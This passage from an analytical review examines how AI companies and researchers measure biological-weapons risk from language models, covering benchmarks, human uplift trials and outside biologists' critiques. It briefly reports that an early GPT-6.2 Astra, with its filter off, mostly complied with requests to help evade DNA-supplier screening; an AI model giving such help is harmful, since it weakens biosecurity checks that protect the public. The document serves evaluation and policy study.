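Other scores on the same test are also hard to reconcile. SecureBio's April report listed a score of 53.2% for GPT-5.5, but SecureBio also described GPT-5.6 Sol's 68% as about nine points better than GPT-5.5, which implies a score near 59% for GPT-5.5. Excluding the roughly 5% of questions that GPT-5.5 refused would explain at most three points of the difference. SecureBio may have retested the finished model or changed its software. Either would be normal, and either could shift a score by more than the gap between successive flagship models.

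SecureBio's external testing of GPT-6.2 Astra led OpenAI to make a more important correction before releasing the model. One test measures whether a model will help someone evade the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. With OpenAI's separate filter switched off, earlier models had refused every such request, but an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1% of them. After SecureBio sent its preliminary findings on October 30, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. The filter had blocked these requests in every version with full safeguards, so the change mattered mostly for cases where someone bypasses the filter or has permission to work without it.

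### What question writers can and cannot judge

A virologist who writes questions can judge whether an answer is correct, whether it would help in a real laboratory, and whether a competent colleague would already know it. For a test of refusals, the writer also has to decide which questions are too dangerous to answer, and experts disagree about this. On BioTIER, Claude Opus 4.6 refused 95% of the hazardous prompts and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 49%. *Five Things* reports that a different Gemini model scored higher than a different Claude model on a similar test from the company Latch.bio, whose writers judged danger by the task rather than by the pathogen named. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because the models differ and Latch.bio's score also rewards helpfulness, but they suggest that a company's ranking on refusals depends on how the test's writers define danger.

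Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*, criticise existing benchmarks for leaving out the parts of an attack that aren't biology, for treating all attackers alike, and for measuring correct answers instead of uplift. They also object to asking about harmless stand-ins for dangerous bacteria. A model could know more or less about a traditional biological weapon than about its stand-in, because less may be public about laboratory work with the weapon, but a lot has been written about how armies used it.

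Their own benchmark has 1,010 open-ended prompts about bacterial threats. In the pilot, 15 people graded 942 answers from one model. They included microbiologists with doctorates, biodefence specialists and people who knew how terrorists and states run covert operations, a better mix than most benchmarks have. Each graded between 200 and 400 answers, so three to six people probably read each one. Grading a single model this way takes a great deal of expert time, whereas a computer can mark the VCT with almost none. But human graders notice errors that a computer might miss, such as a few answers in which the model mistook the bacterium brucella for Brussels sprouts.

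Even a well-graded answer covers only one part of a long job. According to *Five Things*, RAND gave biological tasks to seven AI agents and found that the leading ones chose a suitable software tool about 80% of the time but repeatedly failed when they had to combine those choices into a complete piece of work. Errors accumulate over a series of choices, as they do over the steps of an attack, so an agent that is right 80% of the time gets five in a row right only about a third of the time. OpenAI has begun to test longer work. Sequitur Research, an outside group, had GPT-6.2 Astra plan and run several weeks of simulated laboratory work on harmless organisms, but OpenAI hasn't yet decided what result would be worrying.

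A written test also doesn't show what a model would come up with unprompted, because the test writer has already chosen the subject. OpenAI tried to fill this gap for GPT-6.2 Astra by inviting two leading experts in pandemic science to question a version without safeguards, using short, open prompts like those of someone looking for a dangerous idea. Turner reports that they found the model weak at combining known biology into new threats. This is consistent with the decision not to classify the model as Critical, but it is two people's opinion of an ability that is hard to measure, and their detailed findings are secret for good reason.

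Written tests also don't measure manual skill or access to a laboratory. Ho and Berg considered these gaps the most important of the sceptics' objections. They thought sceptics might overrate the importance of manual skill, because virologists who discuss the risks of synthetic viruses don't rank it far above the other obstacles. Researchers have also had novices take the virology test with a model's help, but this still measures only written answers.

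Ackerman and colleagues asked their graders to estimate how likely an ordinary user would be to accept each answer rather than rephrase the question or look elsewhere. This is a useful thing to ask, and few other benchmarks include anything like it. But a microbiologist can only guess what an ordinary user would do, and the virologists who forecast the laboratory trial greatly overestimated how well similar people would perform.

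## Controlled trials with human participants

An uplift trial tests how much an AI model helps ordinary users. Researchers give some participants a model and internet access, give the others only internet access, and set everyone the same work. This is the most direct way to test for OpenAI's High threshold, which concerns help to novices. Such trials are slow and expensive, and their results depend on choices that scientists make months before the first participant arrives.

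### How scientists design an uplift trial

Scientists have little guidance on these choices. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) says the field has "virtually no established standards of best practice", and notes that organisations define uplift differently. RAND counts any improvement in what people can do with AI, while the UK's AI Safety Institute means improvement at harmful tasks that bad actors might carry out.

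The participants should resemble the attackers in the threat model. For a trial with novices, a biologist must decide how much experience disqualifies someone. In the 153-person laboratory trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), the limit was two weeks of hands-on work in the main techniques. Researchers then assign participants to groups at random, so that talent and background differ between the groups only by chance.

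The comparison group needs internet access without AI, which is hard to arrange because search engines now show AI summaries. Hong and colleagues blocked chatbots, AI summaries, email and messaging, and let participants read forums but not post questions. In the exit survey, 4 of the 76 people in this group still admitted to occasionally using AI, but excluding them did not change the conclusions.

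Someone also has to decide how good the help should be for the group using AI. To measure the worst case, a company should switch off the safety filters and teach participants to use the model well. Most of the specialists interviewed for *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard, thought that participants in safety tests should have some training or already know the tools. Otherwise they may not realise, for instance, that they can show a chatbot a photograph of a failed experiment.

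Trials depend on bench scientists most for the choice of task. Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biology at RAND, points out in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* that nobody can test biology end to end, because that would mean having someone build a bioweapon. Scientists therefore pick harmless work that calls for similar skills, and only someone with experience of both kinds of work can judge whether beginners would fail at the same points. Hong and colleagues had participants make a virus that causes no disease and can't reproduce by itself. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, describes this virus as generally simpler to build than influenza in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

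Graders shouldn't know which group a participant belongs to, a practice called blinding, since their expectations could affect the marks. Blinding works well when a machine counts living cells but less well when an expert reads an essay, because participants with access to an AI model tend to submit longer answers, and an experienced grader could often guess the group from the style.

Researchers should also state the main outcome before they see any results, so that they can't pick whichever measure came out best afterwards. Deciding what counts as success is a scientific judgement, and scientists may have to revise it. After their trial ended, Hong and colleagues lowered the amount of virus required from participants to a fifth of the original, because they had supplied too little material for anyone to produce the full amount reliably. They made the change before the analysts knew who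 had been in which group, so it is unlikely to have favoured either one.

### Trials of written plans

The earliest trials tested planning on paper. In 2023 Mouton, Lucas and Guest of RAND had teams draw up plans for a biological attack. They found no statistically significant difference between plans made with a language model and plans made with only the internet. (A difference is statistically significant if luck alone would produce one that large less than, usually, 5% of the time.)

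OpenAI and Gryphon Scientific then tested 100 people working alone, half of them biologists with PhDs and half students. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) explains that Gryphon's specialists wrote five tasks covering the stages of making a biological threat. They based each task on a different agent so that participants wouldn't learn too much about any one agent. A virologist from Gryphon graded the answers blind, and a second expert checked the grades. GPT-4 raised the biologists' average accuracy score by 0.88 points on a 10-point scale and the students' by 0.25.

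Neither gain was statistically significant, and with about 25 people on each side of each comparison, only a very large gain could have been. Only the biologists had a version of GPT-4 that didn't refuse dangerous questions, so comparing the two gains isn't a fair way to judge which group benefits more. OpenAI chose a score of 8 out of 10 as a sign of concern, but admitted it didn't know how large a gain would matter in practice.

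#### Anthropic's acquisition trial

Anthropic reported a much larger effect in 2025. Its *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a trial in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans against a detailed list of criteria. According to the system card for Claude Opus 4, people with that model scored 2.53 times as high as people without it. Their plans also contained substantially fewer critical failures, meaning mistakes serious enough to make the whole plan fail.

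That number depended heavily on the graders. In its post, Anthropic doesn't say how it chose them, how many there were, whether they knew which plans came from which group, or what kind of experts they were. A panel of bench scientists could have given quite different marks from a panel of weapons specialists.

The threshold is harder to defend. Ho and Berg had already questioned Anthropic's fivefold threshold for significant additional risk, and Anthropic does not explain in the post how it chose that multiple. A ratio also depends heavily on how well the comparison group does. The internet-only group scored 25%, so the group with Claude Opus 4 scored about 63%. If Anthropic had happened to recruit abler people for the internet-only group and they had scored 35%, the ratio would have been only 1.8, although the assisted plans would have been just as good. Anthropic could instead have based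 the threshold on the number of plans without a critical failure, which an outside biologist could dispute more easily.

Anthropic itself calls trials of this kind "imperfect proxies", since a written plan leaves out practical skill, materials and persistence.

### Novices at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. On one of these, SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, they scored 28% with AI models and 5% with only the internet. Expert virologists working without AI had averaged 22%.

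A gain that large is hard to dismiss, but the comparison with the experts is inexact because they had 15 to 30 minutes per question, whereas the novices had what the researchers call ample time. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered all the written tests over two months, and some participants in the study had experience of evaluating language models. The researchers had each person alternate between working with and without models from one task to the next. This controls for differences in ability, but ten people are a small sample for claims about novices in general. Without models, the novices did little better than random guessing, so nearly all the knowledge in their assisted answers must have come from the models.

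With models, novices' accuracy across all the tasks rose by a factor of roughly three and a half, from about 5% to a little over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe these novices as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio.

Models made no clear difference on one task, a long virology design exercise, where novices scored 53% with them and 58% without. All participants had received the key scientific paper in advance. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed most of the models' advantage, because participants no longer had to find the right source. The researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so this explanation is tentative.

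About 90% of the participants with access to models gave no indication of having trouble with the safeguards, though some may have had trouble and not mentioned it. The figure also covers only models from the first half of 2025.

### 153 novices in a laboratory

Hong and colleagues tested whether this kind of help carries over to physical work. From June 26 to August 22, 2025, their participants came to a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Most were undergraduates, and about half studied a biological science. The researchers gave 77 of them, chosen at random, access to the internet and to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone had four hours of training in how to use chatbots before learning which group they were in.

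The researchers gave participants goals but no instructions, so they had to find a procedure, work out what the equipment did, and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. Three of the five tasks were the core of the work needed to make a virus from a known genetic sequence, and the main outcome was whether a person completed all three. Two couriers collected the samples under code names and mixed the groups together before anyone assessed the samples.

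| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling pieces of DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring a quantity of RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

Almost everyone failed to complete the core tasks, and the group with models did very slightly worse. None of the differences in the table is statistically significant. Cell growing came closest to significance, and the group with models also succeeded at it about six days sooner. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% succeeded at this task with models and 63% without, a statistically significant difference. But Hong and colleagues made several such comparisons without adjusting for how many they made, and leaving out people who dropped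 out weakens the protection that random assignment gives against other differences between the groups.

The researchers also measured how far each person got. The group with models was ahead on 21 of 22 smaller steps, all except the last step of DNA assembly.

Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model that accounted for differences in task difficulty and participants' ability. They estimated that access to AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 (about a quarter less likely) to 2.62 (more than twice as likely). They put the probability that access helps at 86%. They ran this analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the outcome they had specified in advance.

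For the three core tasks together, the statistical model gave a gain of only 1.32 times, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35, compared with 1.42 times per task. If the tasks were independent, the per-task gain would compound to 2.9 times over three tasks and more than 8 times over a six-step attack. The benefit varied between tasks, and DNA assembly held people back. Of the 14 people with AI models who produced the virus, only 4 finished all the core tasks, compared with 5 of 9 in the internet-only group.

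### What the laboratory trial could detect

With so few completions, one or two people could have reversed the result. The internet-only group had five completions, so the group with models would have needed 13 for the difference to be statistically significant under the trial's own test. That would have been a completion rate of 17%, more than two and a half times the internet-only group's rate.

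The size of trial needed to detect a given effect follows from a standard formula. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from a rate p₁ to a rate p₂, using a test that allows for either group to do better, the number of people in each group is

n = (1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p̄ is the average of the two rates. For a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%, this comes to (0.83 + 0.35)² ÷ 0.066², or about 320. Smaller effects need far larger groups.

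| True effect of having a model | Completion rate with a model | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 1.42 times | 9.4% | About 1,500 |
| 2 times | 13.2% | About 320 |
| 3 times | 19.8% | About 100 |

Hong and colleagues had about 76 people per group. They used a one-sided test, which looks only for a benefit and is somewhat more sensitive, but it would still need about 250 people per group to reliably detect a doubling of the odds of finishing. By their own calculation, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

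The finding of "no significant difference" doesn't show that the models had no effect. The interval around the main result runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with models cutting completions by about three quarters or multiplying them by 2.6. (The pooled estimate has the same upper limit by coincidence.) A company that cites this trial as proof that its models don't help novices is claiming more than the trial can support.

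The trial did rule out some large effects. The upper end of the interval for the main outcome is about 7 extra completions per 100 people. Righetti, a senior author of the trial, had proposed a laboratory threshold of 10 extra per 100 in his earlier report. On this evidence, mid-2025 models fell short of that threshold, at least for beginners with eight weeks and a well-stocked laboratory. The comparison is rough because his threshold concerned science graduates making influenza.

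The researchers had expected the work to be much easier for participants. They predicted that 18.8% of the internet-only group and 40.4% of the group with models would finish, and 75 people per group would have been more than enough to detect a gap that wide. They based those rates on simulations, and later wrote that the work had proved considerably harder for novices than expert consultation and pilot testing suggested. Because the experts overestimated novices, the trial lost much of its ability to detect an effect.

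A future trial could recruit more people or use an outcome that more of them reach, such as growing cells. About half the participants managed that, and differences are easier to see when success rates are near 50%. But success at one task is a less direct measure of whether someone could make a virus, as Active Site acknowledges.

### Why written tests and laboratory results disagree

Roughly the same generation of models helped novices outscore experts on a written virology test but made no clear difference in the laboratory. The wide uncertainty interval around the laboratory result explains only part of this conflict. Models multiplied novices' virology test scores by more than five, and an effect that large is well outside the interval.

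The best-supported explanation is that beginners can't tell when a model is wrong. In the DNA task, models often gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with models first requested materials sooner than the others, but they asked for the correct ones at about the same rate. Joe Torres, who led the trial with Righetti, says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Such an answer can waste days of laboratory work, but loses only one mark on a written test. This explanation also fits the table, since DNA assembly is the only task where the group with models did worse than the group without them.

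If it is right, people who already know some biology should gain more. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic found biologists with PhDs work faster and write better virology protocols with its models than with only the internet. Every one of those protocols still contained an error that would have made the experiment fail. The finding also covers only written protocols. Torres says the field still lacks good data on whether AI helps experienced bench scientists more than it helps people who are just very good at using AI.

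Novices may also use models poorly. Zhang and colleagues found that models answering alone often beat novices who were using them. On SecureBio's molecular biology test, models alone scored 49%, compared with 25% for novices with models. In the laboratory, 40% of the people with models never uploaded a picture, and some barely used the models. However, Hong and colleagues found that heavier users were not significantly more successful at growing cells. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a real benefit from heavier use.

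Many biologists would name manual skill as the main barrier. Both groups in the laboratory said YouTube had helped them most, ahead of any single chatbot, which makes sense because people learn delicate movements better by watching them. But more than half the participants taught themselves to grow cells, a task that was thought to depend heavily on manual skill and one where models seemed to help. In an eight-person pilot Anthropic ran in 2024, everyone also did surprisingly well at basic laboratory procedures, including those with only the internet, and Anthropic found no sign of uplift. These results support those who think tacit knowledge is a smaller barrier than biologists tend to assume, at least for basic techniques.

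Written tests and the laboratory trial measure success differently. A benchmark gives a mark for each correct answer, whereas the trial counted a participant who completed two core tasks and nearly finished the last one as a failure. The group with access to models was consistently ahead on the smaller steps, which reflect partial progress. More of that group might have finished with another month, but so might more of the internet-only group.

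These explanations are compatible, and Hong and colleagues didn't try to separate them. A trial could do so by giving some novices much more training with AI, or by pairing some with a biologist who only points out the model's mistakes.

### What the trial says about late-2026 models

Participants in the laboratory mostly used o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4. GPT-5 became available to them about two weeks before the trial ended, and Claude Opus 4.1 in the final week. Models have since improved on the virology test. More importantly, Torres told Hindustan Times that newer models seem less likely to invent plausible but wrong genetic sequences. Those errors were a main obstacle in the DNA task, which mattered most. If models have largely stopped making them, the 2025 result may no longer hold for that task.

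Today's better models do not necessarily give novices a large advantage, because beginners still have limited time in the laboratory and can still contaminate samples. But Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, partly because other developers have since built models and tools specifically for laboratory work.

The figures for the internet-only group should stay useful for longer because they don't depend on any model. About 1 in 15 novices completed the core tasks without AI, and Righetti told Hindustan Times that the success of any novices at all should not be dismissed. However, the novices already had the materials and equipment in place, and they completed the tasks separately. The researchers deliberately chose tasks that didn't fit together into a usable whole.

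### The Frontier Model Forum study and its successor

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced in *Latest from the FMF* that it was funding a large laboratory study of novices together with Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics. That study appears to be the one that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. The Forum didn't name the researchers, but both organisations funded the published trial, and the type of laboratory, the comparison with an internet-only group and the advisory board all match. However, the Forum planned to give participants "a leading multimodal AI model", while participants in the published trial could choose from several.

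AI companies might prefer a finding of no uplift, and staff from six of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, helped design and run the trial. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the ten-person advisory board, which had to authorise publication. The board also included specialists in virology, biosecurity and national security. Jens Kuhn, the bioweapons expert who reviewed chatbot transcripts for The New York Times, was a member. According to Hong and colleagues, the funders advised on the design but had no authority over it. An independent statistician assigned the groups, and the researchers registered their main outcome in advance and published their code, which would have made it difficult for a funder to influence the result undetected.

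Active Site planned to publish a follow-up trial later in 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by early October. Any study like this is slow compared with the pace of model releases. Four new frontier models with better biological abilities came out in the six months it took to publish the first trial. The laboratory sessions alone took eight weeks, most of the time between OpenAI's releases of GPT-6 and GPT-6.2. A company that wanted such a trial to inform a release would have to delay the release for months. Otherwise, the results can only help it interpret the quicker tests it runs on later models.

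## What biologists outside the companies object to

Even with better trials, people would still argue about whether AI companies understand the biology they are testing. Some biologists outside the companies say that people who have never designed or grown a virus exaggerate the danger, while others think the precautions are too weak. Most of these critics write about AI and biological weapons in general, and few have examined a company's assessment in detail, so even a critic who is right about the biology may be wrong about a particular company.

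Individual essays are also a poor guide to what most biologists think, because people with mild opinions seldom write them. The Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review (2026) noted that quite a few scientists consider existing precautions sufficient.

### Designing a new virus

Belshaw's *AI-engineered superviruses probably aren't going to kill us all any time soon* quotes at length from an essay by Claus Wilke, a professor at the University of Texas at Austin who works in statistics and integrative biology. Wilke writes that he has designed viruses on a computer, that his job involves developing and evaluating AI systems for protein design, and that he knows "a bit of virology". He was answering the economist Noah Smith, not criticising a company's tests.

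Wilke argues that viruses generally face a trade-off between killing people and spreading. H3N2 flu spreads easily because it infects the upper airways. H5N1 bird flu infects the lower lungs, which makes the illness worse but limits its spread. Nobody has done the basic science needed to combine easy spread with severe illness, and Wilke sees no reason to think an AI could work it out without long and expensive experiments. He accepts that someone might one day kill hundreds or even a couple of thousand people with an AI-designed agent. He is confident that an attack killing millions is not a worry for at least a few decades, and he doubts that a designed virus could do more damage than COVID-19.

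The trade-off has exceptions, such as smallpox, which spread between people and killed five to eight million Aztecs in 1519 and 1520 alone, according to estimates that Transformer cites. Still, Wilke gives good reasons to doubt that AI will soon produce a virus that ends civilisation.

Wilke's argument is much less reassuring about the companies' thresholds, which are far lower. The top of his range for a plausible attack is close to what OpenAI counts as severe harm. COVID-19 killed many millions, so a virus could stay below his ceiling and still cause everything OpenAI associates with its Critical level. His case against that level rests on his belief that designing such a virus is virtually impossible for now. He offers little against the High level, which concerns known agents that nobody needs to design.

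Wilke also has a low opinion of most design tools. *Omniscience is Not Omnipotence*, by eurydicelives, quotes him as saying that new computational methods usually disappoint him when he tries them, and that the only successful strategy is to try a great many things. How discouraging this is depends on how many attempts it takes. Jason Kaelber, who works on AI-assisted bioengineering and on how viruses jump between species, gives figures for one common task, designing a protein that binds to a target. About one design in a thousand worked in 2022, compared with about half in 2025 (Kaelber, *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, 2026).

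The table converts success rates into the number of designs a team would need for a 90% chance that at least one works, assuming designs succeed or fail independently. The middle row comes from an experiment in which researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI to design whole viruses that infect bacteria.

| Design task | Share that worked | Designs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Protein that binds to a target, 2022 | 1 in 1,000 | About 2,300 |
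| Whole virus that infects bacteria | 16 of 285 | About 40 |
| Protein that binds to a target, 2025 | 1 in 2 | 4 |

If these rates are right, trial and error takes much less work than it did in 2022, at least for proteins. But "worked" means only that the protein bound to its target or the virus could infect bacteria. Neither result shows that anyone could design a more complicated property, such as how a virus spreads among people. In the War on the Rocks article, Kaelber adds that every virus that survived was at least 92% identical to an existing one, which supports Wilke's view that current tools rearrange what nature has already produced.

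Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who writes weekly essays on risky virology research, doubts that the result with bacterial viruses would carry over to human disease. In *Academics, it's so simple. Do no harm*, he points out that the design model learned from 14,266 genomes of one group of bacterial viruses. He says there would be very little equivalent data on animal viruses that have adapted to spread between people. He was responding to Allison Berke, a senior engineer at RAND, who had answered "sure" when asked in a panel discussion whether AI could start a pandemic, and he wanted to know how she could be certain.

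Berke sounded less certain when she told Scientific American that nobody is clear on how training data translate into a model's abilities. A model might need data on flu viruses to re-create the 1918 pandemic strain, or it might be able to extrapolate from viral genomes in general. She and Wain-Hobson therefore seem to agree on what is unknown, but they disagree about what to assume in the meantime, a question on which virologists have no special authority.

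### Growing it and turning it into a weapon

*Omniscience is Not Omnipotence*, an essay by eurydicelives, who doesn't state any credentials, responds to Smith's scenario in which an angry teenager has an AI agent design a deadly virus and find a laboratory to make it. The essay argues that most obstacles in biology are physical. Materials are expensive, suppliers want to know who is buying, colleagues notice unusual orders, and several steps fail more than 10% of the time even when competent people do them. A beginner also wouldn't know what to ask, and an AI can't be relied on to provide information the beginner hasn't asked for. Similarly, novices using AI models in the 153-person laboratory trial often couldn't tell when a model was wrong.

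The essay is weaker on people who already have laboratory access. The author says they could attempt an attack without AI, which is true, but a tool that speeds up a skilled person's work could still raise the chance of success. The author supports safeguards, rates the risk as very small rather than zero, and accepts that people who discuss the subject in private may have better arguments than the public ones. That last caveat applies to most of these objections, since outside biologists are responding to the public version of the threat, usually a teenager in a bedroom, because OpenAI keeps its detailed scenarios secret.

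Writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024) conclude from the history of weapons programmes that skill in handling pathogens is a greater barrier than getting hold of materials. They note that biological attacks have been extremely rare and that non-state groups have used only basic methods, as when a cult contaminated salad bars with salmonella. Unlike nuclear material, living organisms change and respond unpredictably to handling, so a weapons programme requires long trial and error.

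They were writing about chatbots of the GPT-4 generation, and part of their argument is now outdated. They said that much, if not all, of what a chatbot could tell a non-expert was available to anyone with above-average search skills. Current models outscore virologists on questions designed so that the answers couldn't be found by searching. The historical evidence holds up better because it doesn't depend on any particular model, but it can support opposite conclusions. If past attackers failed because they lacked skill, AI matters very little if it can't supply that skill and a great deal if it can. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, thinks it can, and says AI tools can substitute for tacit knowledge that once took decades to acquire. The laboratory trial is the most direct evidence so far on whether AI can supply skill, but it was too small to settle the question.

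Lentzos and colleagues also object to how people assess the risk. They want a more structured analysis and suggest it could come from individual states, independent experts or a scientific advisory body under the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons. They don't name AI companies as a possible source.

### Those who want stronger precautions

David Relman and Kevin Esvelt, who have both tested models for AI companies, say that chatbots give away too much. Cassidy Nelson, a British biosecurity specialist, compares the existing guardrails to "a flimsy wooden fence", according to Newser's *On This AI Front, 'Very Large Potential for Destruction'*. This complaint is more about safeguards than about tests, since a company could measure a model's abilities accurately and still have weak safeguards.

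Jeff Coller, an RNA biologist, is alarmed by the prospect of AI-designed pathogens. In *We Aren't Ready for the New Age of Biological Threats*, he writes that someone with a properly trained AI model could produce a dangerous design without great difficulty, and that AI can now design a pathogen faster than people can develop a countermeasure. He wants a permanent government programme to produce vaccines and treatments quickly.

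Coller's main evidence is the same set of 16 viruses that Wain-Hobson discusses. Coller emphasises that some of them infected bacteria better than the natural virus did, while Wain-Hobson points to the 269 designs that failed and questions whether the experiment was a success. Both have the facts right. An attacker needs only one working design, so the failures don't offer much reassurance if attempts are cheap. But Coller's claim depends on a comparable success rate for viruses that infect people, which nobody has shown.

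Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, told The New York Times that models like Claude have a relatively limited net effect on current biosecurity risk, according to the Greek news site Enikos. He thinks this could change as developers improve models built specifically for biological research. If so, the best-known assessments focus on the less important kind of AI.

### An anonymous biologist's critique of Anthropic

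None of these critics examined a company's biology tests question by question. In June 2026, an anonymous biologist examined one public benchmark that way in *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, a guest post for the newsletter at cremieux.xyz. The biologist accuses Anthropic of making strong claims about biological risk while showing little public evidence of competence in biology.

The author first complains that outsiders can't inspect Anthropic's private tests. The system card for Claude Fable 5 lists automated tests of virology tasks, evading the checks on DNA orders and designing RNA sequences. The author wants to know what data the tests used, how Anthropic ran them, what answers the model gave and how the answers were graded. Epoch AI's reviewers had made a similar complaint a year earlier. Anthropic could keep dangerous questions secret and still publish its software settings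 and grading method.

The author also finds it suspicious that Anthropic uses a multiple-choice virology exam with images to measure risk. The description matches SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test. If that is the test, outside virologists wrote it, and its quality depends little on Anthropic's own biologists.

#### The errors in BioMysteryBench

Since the private tests aren't available, the author turned to a public one. Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude's bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026) introduced 99 questions in April. They test bioinformatics, the analysis of biological data by computer, and aren't meant to measure weapons risk. Experts wrote the questions from real datasets, and each writer had to submit a worked analysis showing that the data contained the answer. Up to five other experts then tried each question. At least one expert solved each of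 76 questions. Anthropic rechecked the rest, removed four as malformed and kept the other 23, which no expert had solved.

The anonymous biologist reported finding several problems within an hour of opening the dataset.

| Alleged problem | The critic's evidence | Likely effect on a model's score, if the critic is right |
|---|---|---|
| A question about a human organ uses mouse data | Looked up several of the genes | Perhaps none, since the organ could still be right |
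| The answer names a sample contaminated with a bacterium, but the sample matches a fungus | Examined the genetic data | A correct answer counts as wrong |
| The answer gives one position for an inserted piece of DNA, where two ways of numbering it are valid | Reasoned from the notation | Some correct answers count as wrong |
| The answer gives the wrong species name for a norovirus | Checked the public database named in the question | A correct answer may count as wrong |
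| Two answers list samples in a suspiciously neat order | Asked OpenAI's Codex, which disagreed | Correct answers count as wrong, unless Codex was mistaken |

The complaints cover six of the 99 questions. The norovirus complaint is easy to check and looks well-founded. The two about sample order are the weakest, because they rely partly on another AI model having the right answer. The author also criticises Anthropic for having a model grade the answers when a fixed answer format would have allowed exact marking.

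It would help to know how many of the six questions are among the 76 that an expert solved and how many are among the 23 that no expert solved. A wrong answer key is less likely for the 76, because at least one other person reached the official answer. Wrong keys should be more common among the 23, because they make a question look unsolvable. If all six were in that group, they would be about a quarter of it. Anthropic's more striking results, in which Claude answered questions that the experts could not, come from the same 23.

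Most of these errors would also make a model look less capable than it is, so a company whose weapons tests had similar faults would tend to underestimate the danger. The anonymous biologist uses the errors to argue that Anthropic exaggerates the danger, but they don't support that conclusion very well.

#### From a public benchmark to private tests

The author argues, roughly, that outsiders can't see Anthropic's risk tests and so have to judge them by the biology they can see. The author considers that biology careless and infers that the risk tests probably are too.

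There are reasons to be cautious about this source. The anonymous author, a self-described "nonprofessional in the field", had not seen the private tests and admitted that "they could be perfectly fine". The author also acknowledged that some of the criticisms may be mistaken, since there was no time to verify every question. Mechanize, which sponsored the post, builds evaluations that AI companies use to train coding agents, and part of the argument relies on Mechanize's essays. Anonymity matters less for the six questions than for the rest, because anyone can apply for access to the dataset and check them.

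The errors are stronger evidence that Anthropic's private tests are poor if careful organisations rarely make the same kind of mistake. Suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 30% chance that the private tests are poor, and that a company with poor private tests would publish a benchmark this flawed 80% of the time. If careful companies did so 10% of the time, the errors should raise the reader's estimate to 77%, but if they did so half the time, it should rise only to 41%. These numbers are invented, and the critique doesn't include the comparison with other organisations' benchmarks that would be needed to estimate the real ones.

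The inference from BioMysteryBench to the private tests would be stronger if the same people or review process had produced both. A researcher on Anthropic's "discovery team" wrote the BioMysteryBench announcement, which is a hint, but not proof, that different staff produced the private tests. The inference would be stronger still if someone with access to the private tests, such as a government evaluator, found similar mistakes in them. An independent biologist could largely refute it by reading a random sample of the private questions. If a sample of 50 contained no errors, the true error rate would probably be below 6%, about the rate that the critic alleges for BioMysteryBench.

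Anthropic's April announcement predates the critique, so it isn't a response to it. But it shows that Anthropic expected some questions to be faulty and had a procedure for finding them. If the critic is right about even the clearest cases, that procedure missed some faulty questions.

#### Slow experiments and gradual progress

The post also disputes a claim by Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI simulation or analysis might soon replace many expensive steps in clinical trials. The author argues that drug companies already think hard about doses and control groups, and that the real limit on progress in biology is the slow work of sampling from living systems. No model, however clever, can reason its way to the best drug among roughly 10⁶⁰ possible molecules. This argument is close to Wilke's point about missing experiments, and it applies to weapons as well as medicines.

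The author concludes from this that abilities will grow gradually and that governments can respond as problems appear. Abilities may well grow gradually, but most of the experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey were wrong by years about when AI would match a top virology team. Gradual progress leaves time to respond only if someone is measuring it accurately, and the author has just argued that Anthropic isn't doing so.

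### Kaelber's reply, and whose expertise counts

In his October 7, 2026 article in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, Kaelber rejects both the prediction that AI will invent a virus capable of ending civilisation and the view that AI adds nothing to what the best human experts can do. He criticises "the dismissiveness of certain biologists", and names Wilke and David Bellamy. He acknowledges that both are AI experts with experience designing synthetic viruses, but thinks their attitude encourages complacency.

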